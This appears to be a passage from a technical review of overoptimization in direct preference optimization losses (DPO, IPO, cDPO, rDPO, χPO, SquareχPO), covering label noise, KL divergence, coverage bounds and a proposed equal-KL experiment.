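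Smaller models did worse. At the same β, the 1B model reached much higher KL than the larger ones, and its performance started to decline almost immediately. DPO and SLiC also overoptimized when Rafailov and colleagues trained a different model, Gemma-2-2B, on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. Penalizing long answers, which are often suspected of causing the decline, did not prevent it and may have made it worse.

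Each configuration was trained only once, and a win rate measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of about three points, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints mean little. The evidence for a decline is that it recurs across losses, model sizes and values of β. The models were small even for 2024, and Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger ones.

### Why SLiC resembled DPO and IPO did not

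SLiC and DPO performed similarly, even though only SLiC stops widening a pair's margin once it reaches 1. Disagreement between labels could explain this. If 73% of the labels on a group of similar pairs favour one kind of response, the margin that minimises DPO's loss on the group is also about 1. During a single pass over the data, a model probably learns mostly what similar pairs have in common, so DPO's lack of a limit would matter only where the labels are more one-sided than this.

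IPO, which uses the squared loss, reached lower KL than the other two losses at the same β, and its win rate declined less. With the 6.9B model it showed little or no decline. The paper prints the squared loss as (m − 1)², which has the same target as the hinge loss, so the position of the target cannot explain the difference. However, when 73% of the labels for a disputed pair favor one response, the hinge loss is minimized at m = 1 and the squared loss at m = 0.46. The squared loss also reduces the margin of any pair that overshoots.

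Rafailov and colleagues connect IPO's result to Azar and colleagues' argument that DPO does not properly enforce the KL constraint. Their measurements weaken the strong version of that argument, because β clearly affected the final KL under all three losses. One pass of training stops well short of the optimum at which β no longer affects the policy on unanimous pairs.

It is also unclear whether IPO performs better than DPO at the same KL. A model that stays closer to the reference covers less of the falling part of the curve, so IPO's smaller decline may be due to its lower KL. Testing this requires IPO runs with a β small enough to reach the same KL as DPO.

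### The fitted curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had described overoptimization in RLHF with a two-parameter curve, and Rafailov and colleagues fitted the same curve to their win rates:

R(d) = d(α − b log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and α and b are fitted constants. When d is small, the first term dominates and quality rises. The logarithm then erodes the gain until the curve peaks at

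d* = exp(α/b − 1),

where its height is b d*. If x is the distance as a multiple of d*, the height relative to the peak is

x(1 − log x).

The constants therefore set only the position and height of the peak, and every fitted curve has the same shape. Quality is 85% of its maximum at half the peak distance, 61% at twice the peak distance, and zero at 2.72 times the peak distance. For example, if quality peaks at a KL of 16, it falls to 61% of its maximum at a KL of 64 and to zero at a KL of 118.

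This curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support a hump-shaped curve in the square root of KL without favouring the logarithmic formula. The formula also gives a win rate of zero at d = 0, where the untrained model would presumably win some comparisons. It is best used to summarise the measured range, not to predict quality outside it.

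### Why accuracy on held-out pairs does not predict win rate

DPO's implicit reward orders a held-out pair correctly if the margin is positive. Rafailov and colleagues compared the share of correctly ordered pairs with the win rate across checkpoints. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and there was no such correlation within each model size. Training loss did not predict the win rate any better.

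Accuracy depends on two recorded responses that someone else chose, while the win rate depends on what the model writes. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) treats win rate as the only grounded evaluation and defines it as an average over the trained model's own responses.

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and that the dataset compares only the first two:

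| Model | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (in no pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| First trained model | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Second trained model | 3% | 1% | 96% |

Both trained models make A three times as probable as B, so they have the same margin, loss and accuracy. The first mostly writes A, but the second nearly always writes C, and the dataset contains no information about C's quality.

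Raw ranking accuracy, which compares the model's probabilities without dividing by the reference model's, is also misleading where overoptimization occurs. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider this measure more relevant because a deployed model samples from its raw probabilities. They found that it rises with the win rate while the model is close to the reference, but that the two become anti-correlated once the model has moved too far.

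Several results for robust losses are accuracy measurements, including the main ones for TPO and FA-DPO and those of Mandal and colleagues. They show that a loss can recover the right order of recorded pairs from bad labels, which is what a separate reward model has to do, but they are weak evidence that the language model writes better answers. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO improved a Pythia model's accuracy but not its win rate. Chowdhury and colleagues also chose ε by accuracy, but the value that orders the most pairs correctly may not produce the best text.

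### The same hump with likelihood on the axis

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained larger models, Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset. They used hinge, DPO and IPO losses at six settings each. They measured the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to held-out chosen responses, rather than KL, and the difference between this average and the one for rejected responses. A reward model then compared the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

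Increasing the likelihood of the chosen responses, or their lead over the rejected ones, did not reliably improve the results. Under DPO and IPO, the runs with very large leads got worse after about 1,000 steps, roughly half a pass through UltraFeedback. The best checkpoints had mid-range values of both likelihood and lead. When Shi and colleagues fitted win probability against likelihood, a quadratic had about a quarter less error than a straight line for both model sizes. A quadratic always fits the same points at least as well as a line, so the size of the improvement matters more than the fact that there was one.

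Rafailov and colleagues point out that if the reference model has been fine-tuned on the chosen responses, the average fall in those responses' log-probability approximates the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one. Win rate again rose and then fell when they plotted it against the square root of this quantity. Some loss of likelihood on chosen responses is therefore normal in successful training, but too much accompanies a decline in win rate. The approximation is less accurate for Shi and colleagues, who started from general instruction-tuned models.

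Shi and colleagues also looked for warning signs that can be measured without a judge. They measured the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens, which is high when the model spreads probability evenly among them. Under DPO and IPO, entropy first rose as the model's answers became more varied, then often began to fall at about the same point as the win probability. They interpret this fall as a sign that the model had lowered the probability of tokens in good responses too far and started to favour others. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising but the total probability of the ten tokens fell, so the model increasingly produced unlikely tokens. This drop in total probability did not appear in their DPO and IPO runs or in any of their runs on the private dataset.

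The losses are harder to compare here than in the Pythia experiment because Shi and colleagues treated the hinge loss differently. They used its older form, which has no reference model, and averaged log-probabilities over tokens for that loss only. They also varied the weight of an extra term that keeps chosen responses likely, which does not correspond to β. Their results confirm that quality can peak and then fall under all three losses, in models of up to 35 billion parameters, but cannot be used to rank the losses by resistance to overoptimization.

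### The missing robust losses

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to plot quality against KL for cDPO, rDPO, WDPO, KLDPO or the total-variation version of DRO. The closest experiments each provide only part of the evidence needed.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, repeated the summarization experiment with Llama-3.2-3B. A "golden" reward model labelled the training pairs and also judged the results. They compared DPO with four variants meant to limit overoptimization:

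- RPO, which adds ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses
- χPO, which adds a stronger penalty for distance from the reference model
- DPO with a length penalty
- IS-DPO, their own method, which gives more weight to pairs whose responses the current model is likely to write

At β = 0.01, the quality of DPO, RPO and the length-penalized version peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO's KL levelled off at about 30, and its quality held.

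None of these variants corrects for wrong labels, but the experiment is still relevant to losses that do. The model that judged the results also produced the labels, so none were wrong by its standard, yet DPO still overoptimized. Even a perfect correction for flipped labels would therefore not remove the overoptimization.

Wu and colleagues come closest to studying label flips and KL together. They trained GPT-2-large with DPO on IMDb reviews, with 0%, 10% or 30% of the labels flipped, and plotted the true reward against KL. With more flips, KL grew more slowly over the single training pass and the reward was lower, which fits the theory that flips shrink the margins. But when they flipped 40% of the labels, reducing β did not bring the reward back to the level of clean training, so smaller margins do not explain all of the damage. These curves are for plain DPO. For Dr. DPO, the KL figure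 at 40% flips mentioned earlier is a single point, which is not enough to show where quality peaks.

Other studies plot performance against KL but do not include the robust losses. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does so at four values of β for DPO and for methods that adjust β or the reference model during training. The ε in the name of its method, ε-DPO, is not a flip rate. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) compares standard and newly discovered losses on the IMDb task at six values of β. Neither study tests label noise. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) includes cDPO, rDPO and ROPO as baselines, but it reports win, tie and loss rates rather than performance against KL.

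Some related evidence comes from RLHF with separate reward models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning was more stable, even without a KL penalty, when the reward model's training suppressed wrong and ambiguous preferences. KL rose steadily and the language model's text did not suddenly become erratic. This suggests that handling bad labels can help during optimization, but it does not show that quality would hold up at high KL.

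### Comparing losses at equal KL

A decisive experiment would vary both the flip rate and the KL budget, and compare the losses at equal KL instead of equal β. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues measured both reward and KL after every 100 training steps, because a slightly higher reward is not necessarily desirable if it comes with much higher KL.

Label noise makes this more important, because it shifts the margin that DPO aims for, as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also derives, and so changes how far the model moves. In the earlier example with a 90% preference for A and 20% of labels flipped, suppose that the reference model is evenly split between A and B and that β is 1. Unlimited data then lead to these results:

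| Loss | Probability of A | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 90% | 0.37 |
| DPO | 74% | 0.12 |
| cDPO | 64% | 0.04 |

rDPO looks best at this β, and it has also moved the model about nine times as far in KL as cDPO. Lowering β to 0.48 for DPO and to 0.27 for cDPO gives all three the same final model. On a single pair with unlimited labels, the three losses therefore trace out one curve of quality against KL and merely stop at different points on it. Any real advantage has to come from how a loss divides a fixed amount of movement among many pairs. rDPO should have some advantage there, because flips shrink strong preferences by a larger fraction than weak ones, but nobody has measured how large it is.

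The experiment could use a gold reward model, as Nguyen and colleagues did. The researchers would sample each label from the Bradley-Terry probabilities that the gold model implies, so that they know the true preference for every pair, and then flip 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. At each flip rate they would train DPO, cDPO, rDPO, IPO, Dr. DPO and KLDPO over a range of β and save checkpoints. They would sample from each checkpoint, use the samples to estimate KL, and score them with the gold model. They could then compare the losses' gold scores at the same few values of KL.

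With five values of β and three random seeds, this takes 360 runs, nearly six times as many as the Pythia study's 63. A smaller version with DPO, cDPO and rDPO at flip rates of 0% and 30% needs 90. Evaluation should use many more than 256 prompts. About 2,500 would reduce the standard error of a win rate to one percentage point, which is practical when a reward model is the judge. Extra rDPO runs with an overestimated ε would also be useful, because overestimating ε can remove the limit on the margin.

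The runs without flipped labels are the control. If rDPO matches DPO there and leads by a similar amount at every KL once labels are flipped, it corrects for the wrong labels but does not reduce overoptimization. If its lead widens as both KL and the flip rate increase, wrong labels contribute to the decline in quality. If cDPO or IPO keeps quality higher at high KL even on clean labels, the benefit must come from something other than correcting labels, such as less memorization. If the curves coincide at every flip rate, the differences that published studies found at equal β came from how far each loss had moved the model.

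## Why limiting margins does not by itself prevent overoptimization

Nobody has yet compared the robust losses at equal KL, but one limitation follows from their algebra. Nearly all of them depend on the policy only through the margins of recorded pairs, so a target margin limits how far apart the two responses in a pair can move, but not how much total probability the pair can lose to responses that nobody compared.

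### Directions in which the loss is flat

Rafailov and colleagues make the argument with linear algebra. A vector holds the change that training has made to the log-probability of each possible response. Each preference pair is represented by a row with +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the row by the vector gives the pair's log-ratio gap h. Stacking the rows gives a matrix with far more columns than rows, so many changes to the vector leave every gap unchanged. These changes form the matrix's null space, and any loss of the form g(m) is constant along them.

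Their smallest example has one prompt, three responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other preferring y₂ to y₁. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy does too. Both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) meet this condition. The loss stays at its minimum as the first two probabilities shrink equally toward zero and the policy approaches (0, 0, 1), which puts all probability on y₃, a response that neither label mentions. The policy can approach (0, 0, 1) but not reach it, because the ratio of two zero probabilities is undefined.

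Smoothing and capping do not change this. With one label in each direction, the terms in ε cancel, so cDPO and rDPO both reduce to the DPO loss. IPO also has its minimum at a margin of 0. The hinge loss is flat at its minimum for every margin between −1 and 1, so even more policies minimize it, and the sigmoid loss is flat everywhere.

Rafailov and colleagues use contradictory labels to meet the conditions of their theorem, but the problem can occur without them, because adding the same amount to the log-probability of both responses in a pair does not change its margin. The contradictory labels only give DPO a finite optimum, which a loss with a target margin already has. Suppose the only label marks A as preferred to B, the reference model gives both the same probability, and β is 1. The cDPO loss with ε = 0.1 is then lowest when A is nine times as probable as B. Probabilities of 90% and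 10% meet this condition, but so do 0.9% and 0.1%, which leave 99% for unseen responses.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result for DPO. The proof assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. A policy then minimizes the DPO loss whenever it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response some positive probability, however small. IPO keeps the rejected response's probability at a fixed fraction of the chosen one's, which prevents it from being zero, but both probabilities can still become negligible.

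Fisch and colleagues find another fault in IPO's fixed target. Suppose the labels prefer y₃ to y₂ and y₂ to y₁. At β = 0.1, each gap has a target of 5 nats, so y₃ ends up 10 nats above y₁. A further label that prefers y₃ to y₁ is more evidence for the same ranking, but it shrinks the total gap to 6.7 nats because the new pair also has a target of 5.

### Where training actually goes

A flat direction in the loss allows bad policies, but training does not necessarily lead to one. If every response had its own adjustable score, each gradient step would raise the chosen response's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the other scores unchanged. Unseen responses could still gain probability, because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives A 1%, B 79% and an unseen response C 20%, and the label prefers A. By the time the margin reaches IPO's target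 of 5 nats, C has risen to 52%. If the margin kept growing to 10 nats, A would gain most of the probability and C would fall to 12%. In this example, IPO's target stops training close to the point where C's probability is highest.

A language model's responses share parameters, which gives training more ways to move probability. Fisch and colleagues study this in a bag-of-words model, which draws each token independently, so a response's probability depends only on how many times each token appears. They prove that DPO steadily lowers an upper bound on the chosen response's probability. The probability moves to strings that repeat whichever token most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

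The same argument extends to any loss of the form g(m). The gradient points along the difference in token counts, so the loss determines only where training stops. For example, if a vocabulary has four words that start out equally likely, and "the cat sat" is chosen over "the dog sat", training raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". The table shows the probabilities when the gap between the two scores reaches each loss's target.

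| Stopping point | Gap h | "the cat sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| IPO, β = 0.5 | 1 nat | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 5 nats | 0.42% | 62% |
| Hinge, β = 0.1 | 10 nats | 0.004% | 96% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1, β = 0.1 | 22 nats | under one in a billion | 99.99% |

A tight enough limit helps, since at 1 nat the chosen response is more probable than it was at the start. This fits the smaller decline that Rafailov and colleagues measured under IPO, which also kept KL lower. But the benefit comes from stopping early, and the same stopping point may be too early for other pairs. Fisch and colleagues note that the chosen response deteriorates faster when the two responses are similar, so stopping early enough to protect similar pairs can leave too little learning on distinct ones. Real language models choose each token in context and do not necessarily collapse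 into repetition.

Rafailov and colleagues tested a more realistic case, a small recurrent network that chooses one of three actions at each of three steps. The 27 possible action sequences stand in for responses. They first trained the network to imitate three of these sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of the three, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

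All three losses tended to move a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the training data, often concentrating it on a few of them. The probability of the preferred sequence could also fall sharply. The DPO results were noisy. One run kept much of its probability on the preferred sequence, and three repetitions at β = 0.1 were erratic. A loss with many equally good solutions would produce this kind of variation.

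The experiment exaggerates the shortage of data by design. Its sequences have no true quality, so it shows a shift in probability but not a decline in performance. But it contains no flipped labels, so a correction for flips would have nothing to correct.

Rafailov and colleagues also suggest a token-level mechanism. The model's score for a token can be read as an estimate of how much reward the rest of the response will earn. That estimate depends on a soft maximum over all possible next tokens, including ones that never appear in training, so if an unseen token's score is too high, the error passes back to the tokens before it. A smaller β brings the soft maximum closer to a true maximum, which makes the estimates more optimistic. This could explain why a model that fits the preference data well can still write badly, but they did not test it directly.

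### When the labels share a bias

Unseen responses are dangerous partly because the model has to extrapolate to them from the preferences recorded in the labels. If annotators favour longer responses, correcting for random label flips restores that bias to full strength.

Suppose that two answers are equally good but 70% of annotators pick the longer one, and that 10% of the labels then flip at random. The dataset favours the longer answer in 66% of comparisons. With unlimited labels and ε = 0.1, DPO learns a 66% preference for the longer answer, cDPO learns 63% and rDPO learns 70%. rDPO correctly recovers what the annotators preferred before the flips, as it is designed to do, but this includes their bias towards length. cDPO learns less of the bias, but it also weakens genuine preferences, because it gives the same margin to a pair in which 70% of annotators favour the better answer.

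A tighter KL budget may even make the model rely more on length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone explained the variation in implicit reward across answers written by the trained models. It explained more of the variation in smaller models and, at every model size, under tighter budgets. They suggest that a model with little room to change learns the simplest features first. Limiting margins also limits how far the model can move, so it might preserve the length bias while preventing the model from learning subtler features.

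Fisch and colleagues tested the effect of a misleading length pattern in preference data. They relabelled a set of Reddit summaries with a reward model, the "oracle", so every label was correct by the standard used for evaluation. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, depending on the set. In the full relabelled data, the longer summary won 61% of the time, counting only pairs in which it was at least 10% longer. A training set in which shorter summaries usually win therefore reverses the oracle's general tendency to favour longer ones.

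The researchers tuned β for DPO and the corresponding coefficient for IPO over seven values each. Their remedy trains the policy to match the reward differences from one or more separate reward models, and it beat both methods whenever the longer summary was preferred half the time or less. IPO's target margin did not solve the problem. Label correction could not have solved it either, because with no flipped labels the correct ε is 0 and rDPO becomes DPO.

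Training made about five passes through each dataset, so memorization may have contributed to these results. They are good evidence that a biased selection of correct labels harms a policy. However, the comparison used oracle reward without matching KL, so it does not establish how much of the harm appears only at large KL.

### When better labels should help

Wrong labels can still make overoptimization worse. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, derive a bound that separates their effect from that of poor coverage. Let e be the typical error in the learned reward differences, as a root mean square over responses that the reference model writes. For a policy π, the average error on its own responses is at most about

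e × √C, where C = average of π(y)/ref(y) over responses drawn from π.

The coverage coefficient C equals 1 when the two models are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference model. The bound holds because an average over π's responses equals an average over the reference model's responses with weights π/ref, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how much those weights can magnify the error.

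Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and e is 0.05. If C is 4, the average error is at most 0.1. If C is 400, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of rewards, so it guarantees nothing. Better labels can reduce e, and halving e allows C to be four times as large for the same bound. But a loss on margins does not directly limit C.

A robust loss should therefore reduce the decline when the policy stays among responses that the data cover reasonably well, wrong labels cause much of the reward error, and those labels are scattered enough for similar, correctly labelled pairs to outweigh them. It is most likely to help when training makes several passes over a small, noisy dataset, because the model then has time to memorize individual flipped labels. In the third pass of the MMPO experiment, DPO's score fell as its margins grew, while the score with finite targets improved, which fits this account.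 The Pythia models that peaked after a quarter of one pass fit it less well.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) addresses errors of this kind in RLHF. Fisch and colleagues describe the method as using a trained model to give the data soft labels. Suppose each round replaces the current label with the average of that label and the model's prediction. A flipped label starts by giving the wrong response a 100% probability of being preferred. If similar pairs keep the model's prediction at 10%, that probability falls to 55%, then 33%, then 21%, so the label favours the correct response after two rounds.

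Averaging the label with the model's prediction works only if the two still differ. A model that has already memorized a flipped label will predict it with nearly 100% probability, so averaging will barely change it. Softer labels also give each pair a finite target margin, as in cDPO, but they still apply only to recorded responses. They can reduce e without reducing C.

### Holding probability in place

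The missing constraint has to distinguish between policies with the same margins. *C2-DPO* (2026) does this by limiting shifts of probability mass. In the earlier example, the reference model gave responses A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Both trained models made A three times as probable as B, but one of them gave the unseen response C 96%. Requiring A and B to keep their combined 80% would rule that model out and leave only the other, which gave A 60%, B 20% and C 20%.

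Preserving the total probability of the two recorded answers is a much weaker constraint for long responses. Two answers of 200 tokens each may together have a negligible probability, so fixing that total barely restricts how the policy distributes the rest. A strict version would also prevent the model from moving probability from two bad recorded answers to a better unseen one.

Another approach is to penalize the policy for assigning low probability to responses that the reference model is likely to generate. Fisch and colleagues do this in pessimistic DPO, which adds a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, the reverse of the direction in the RLHF objective. In the same three-response example, the two policies have identical margins, but the penalty is 0.12 for the one that keeps C at 20% and 2.2 for the one that raises it to 96%.

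The penalty is less effective against a small but harmful shift of probability to a rare response. Suppose the policy gives 10% of its probability to a response that the reference model writes one time in a million, and otherwise keeps the original proportions. The KL used in the penalty is then only 0.11, while the KL in the usual direction is 1.1 and the coverage coefficient C is about 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that adding such a penalty to DPO does not give the coverage guarantee they seek, except under a convexity condition that language models do not meet. In the length experiment, pessimistic DPO did not improve on the distillation methods.

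### χPO: a penalty on poor coverage

χPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, penalizes C itself. C equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference model, so they add that divergence to the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. Repeating DPO's derivation then changes one function in the loss. With z = π(y)/ref(y), DPO uses β log z as the implicit reward and χPO uses

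β(z + log z).

The loss is still −log σ of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' implicit rewards, but it clips that difference to a fixed range, so a pair contributes no gradient once its difference reaches the limit.

When z is large, the extra term heavily penalizes further increases. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the policy at the optimum of the KL objective can make a response up to 22,000 times as probable as the reference model does. At χPO's optimum, the limit is about 9 times.

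The extra term also distinguishes the two trained models in the three-response example. DPO gives both a margin of 1.10β, while χPO gives the policy with 20% on C a margin of 2.10β and the one with 96% on C a margin of 1.15β. The first policy therefore has lower χPO loss when A is labelled as preferred. But in the example with contradictory labels, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the policies approaching (0, 0, 1) still have equal loss, because χPO, like DPO, compares only recorded responses.

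The theorem excludes such policies by assumption. It requires the difference in implicit reward between any two responses, recorded or not, to stay below a bound V, which limits z to roughly V/β. Huang and colleagues argue that this is a mild restriction, because the ideal policy satisfies it and any policy that doesn't could be discarded. The assumption is reasonable in theory, but nobody can check every response a language model might write, and the clipping in the loss acts only on recorded pairs. Training could therefore still produce a policy that the theorem excludes.

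Under these conditions, and if the model class contains the ideal policy, χPO's shortfall in reward against any comparison policy is at most of order

√(C*/n) + βC* + 1/(βn),

leaving out factors that depend on the reward range, V and the size of the model class. Here n is the number of pairs and C* is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy. The first term is sampling error, the second is the cost of staying near the reference model, and the third is the risk of exploiting errors in the learned reward. A larger β raises the second term and lowers the third.

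C* depends only on the policy that χPO has to match, whereas the corresponding coefficient in DPO's guarantee depends on every policy that training might produce. The χPO bound has no term for flipped labels because it assumes that the recorded preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows why coverage matters even when no labels are flipped. There are four possible responses: a safe one with reward ½, a common bad one with reward 0, and two rare ones, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. A dataset of ten pairs contains neither rare response about 12% of the time, and the learner may then guess wrong about which of the two is good. The table shows the optimal policies after a wrong guess, with β = 0.1.

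| Response | True reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 5% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Common, bad | 0 | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| Average true reward | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO does much worse than the untrained reference model, and χPO does better. But the contrast depends on β. With the best β for this case, about 0.55, DPO would reach 0.34. If β shrinks as 1/log n, DPO's shortfall relative to the safe response decreases as 1/√n in this example, the same rate as χPO's. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every β.

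### SquareχPO: noise and coverage together

χPO limits the damage from poor coverage but keeps DPO's logistic loss, which gives a strongly contradicted label nearly full weight. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, replace that loss with a squared error on probabilities. Let p be the model's probability for the recorded label, computed from χPO's clipped margin. The loss for one pair is

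(1 − p)².

This is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. It never exceeds 1, whereas −log p has no upper limit. Ignoring the clipping, its gradient weight is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.013 at −5 and 0.00009 at +5. Like the sigmoid loss, it gives contested pairs less weight. With many labels, though, its optimum still matches the strength of the preference, so if 80% of labels favour A, the best prediction is 80%.

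SquareχPO also corrects for flips at a known rate. The flips that Zhou and colleagues have in mind are deliberate: to protect annotators' privacy, a system reverses each label with a fixed probability f before storing it. The designers choose f, so it needs no estimating. Let q be the model's probability that the first response listed in a pair beats the second, whichever one the label names. The label is +1 if it names the first response and −1 if it names the second. The loss becomes

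(2q − 1 − label/(1 − 2f))².

Dividing the labels by 1 − 2f cancels the average effect of the flips, as in rDPO. With f = 0.1, the labels become +1.25 and −1.25.

Some corruption has no known rate or pattern. Zhou and colleagues model it by assuming that a share α of labels, up to one half, comes from an arbitrary source that may differ from pair to pair, such as one that always picks the longer answer. More data cannot remove the resulting error. If 60% of people prefer A and α is 0.1, the recorded share could be anywhere from 54% to 64%, and we cannot tell from the labels whether it is too high or too low.

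The guarantees differ in the coverage they require and the noise they allow.

| Method | What the data must cover | Label noise allowed |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO | Every direction in the feature space | Random flips at a known rate |
| χPO | The comparison policy | No flips |
| SquareχPO | The comparison policy | Random flips at a known rate, and a share α of arbitrary labels |

Zhou and colleagues report that when labels are only flipped at random, the error falls as 1/√n, even if the policy is not log-linear. SquareχPO inherits χPO's coverage requirement, along with the need to keep implicit rewards bounded. The squared loss and the flip correction deal with the labels, and would not limit C if used with DPO's ordinary margin.

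Zhou and colleagues also find that the order of the two kinds of noise matters. Suppose that two answers are equally good, that 5% of labels come from a source that always favours the longer one, and that the privacy system flips 40% of labels. If the bias enters before the privacy flips, the model learns a 52.5% preference for the longer answer after correction. If it enters afterwards, because someone tampers with the stored labels, the correction multiplies the bias by five and the model learns a 62.5% preference.
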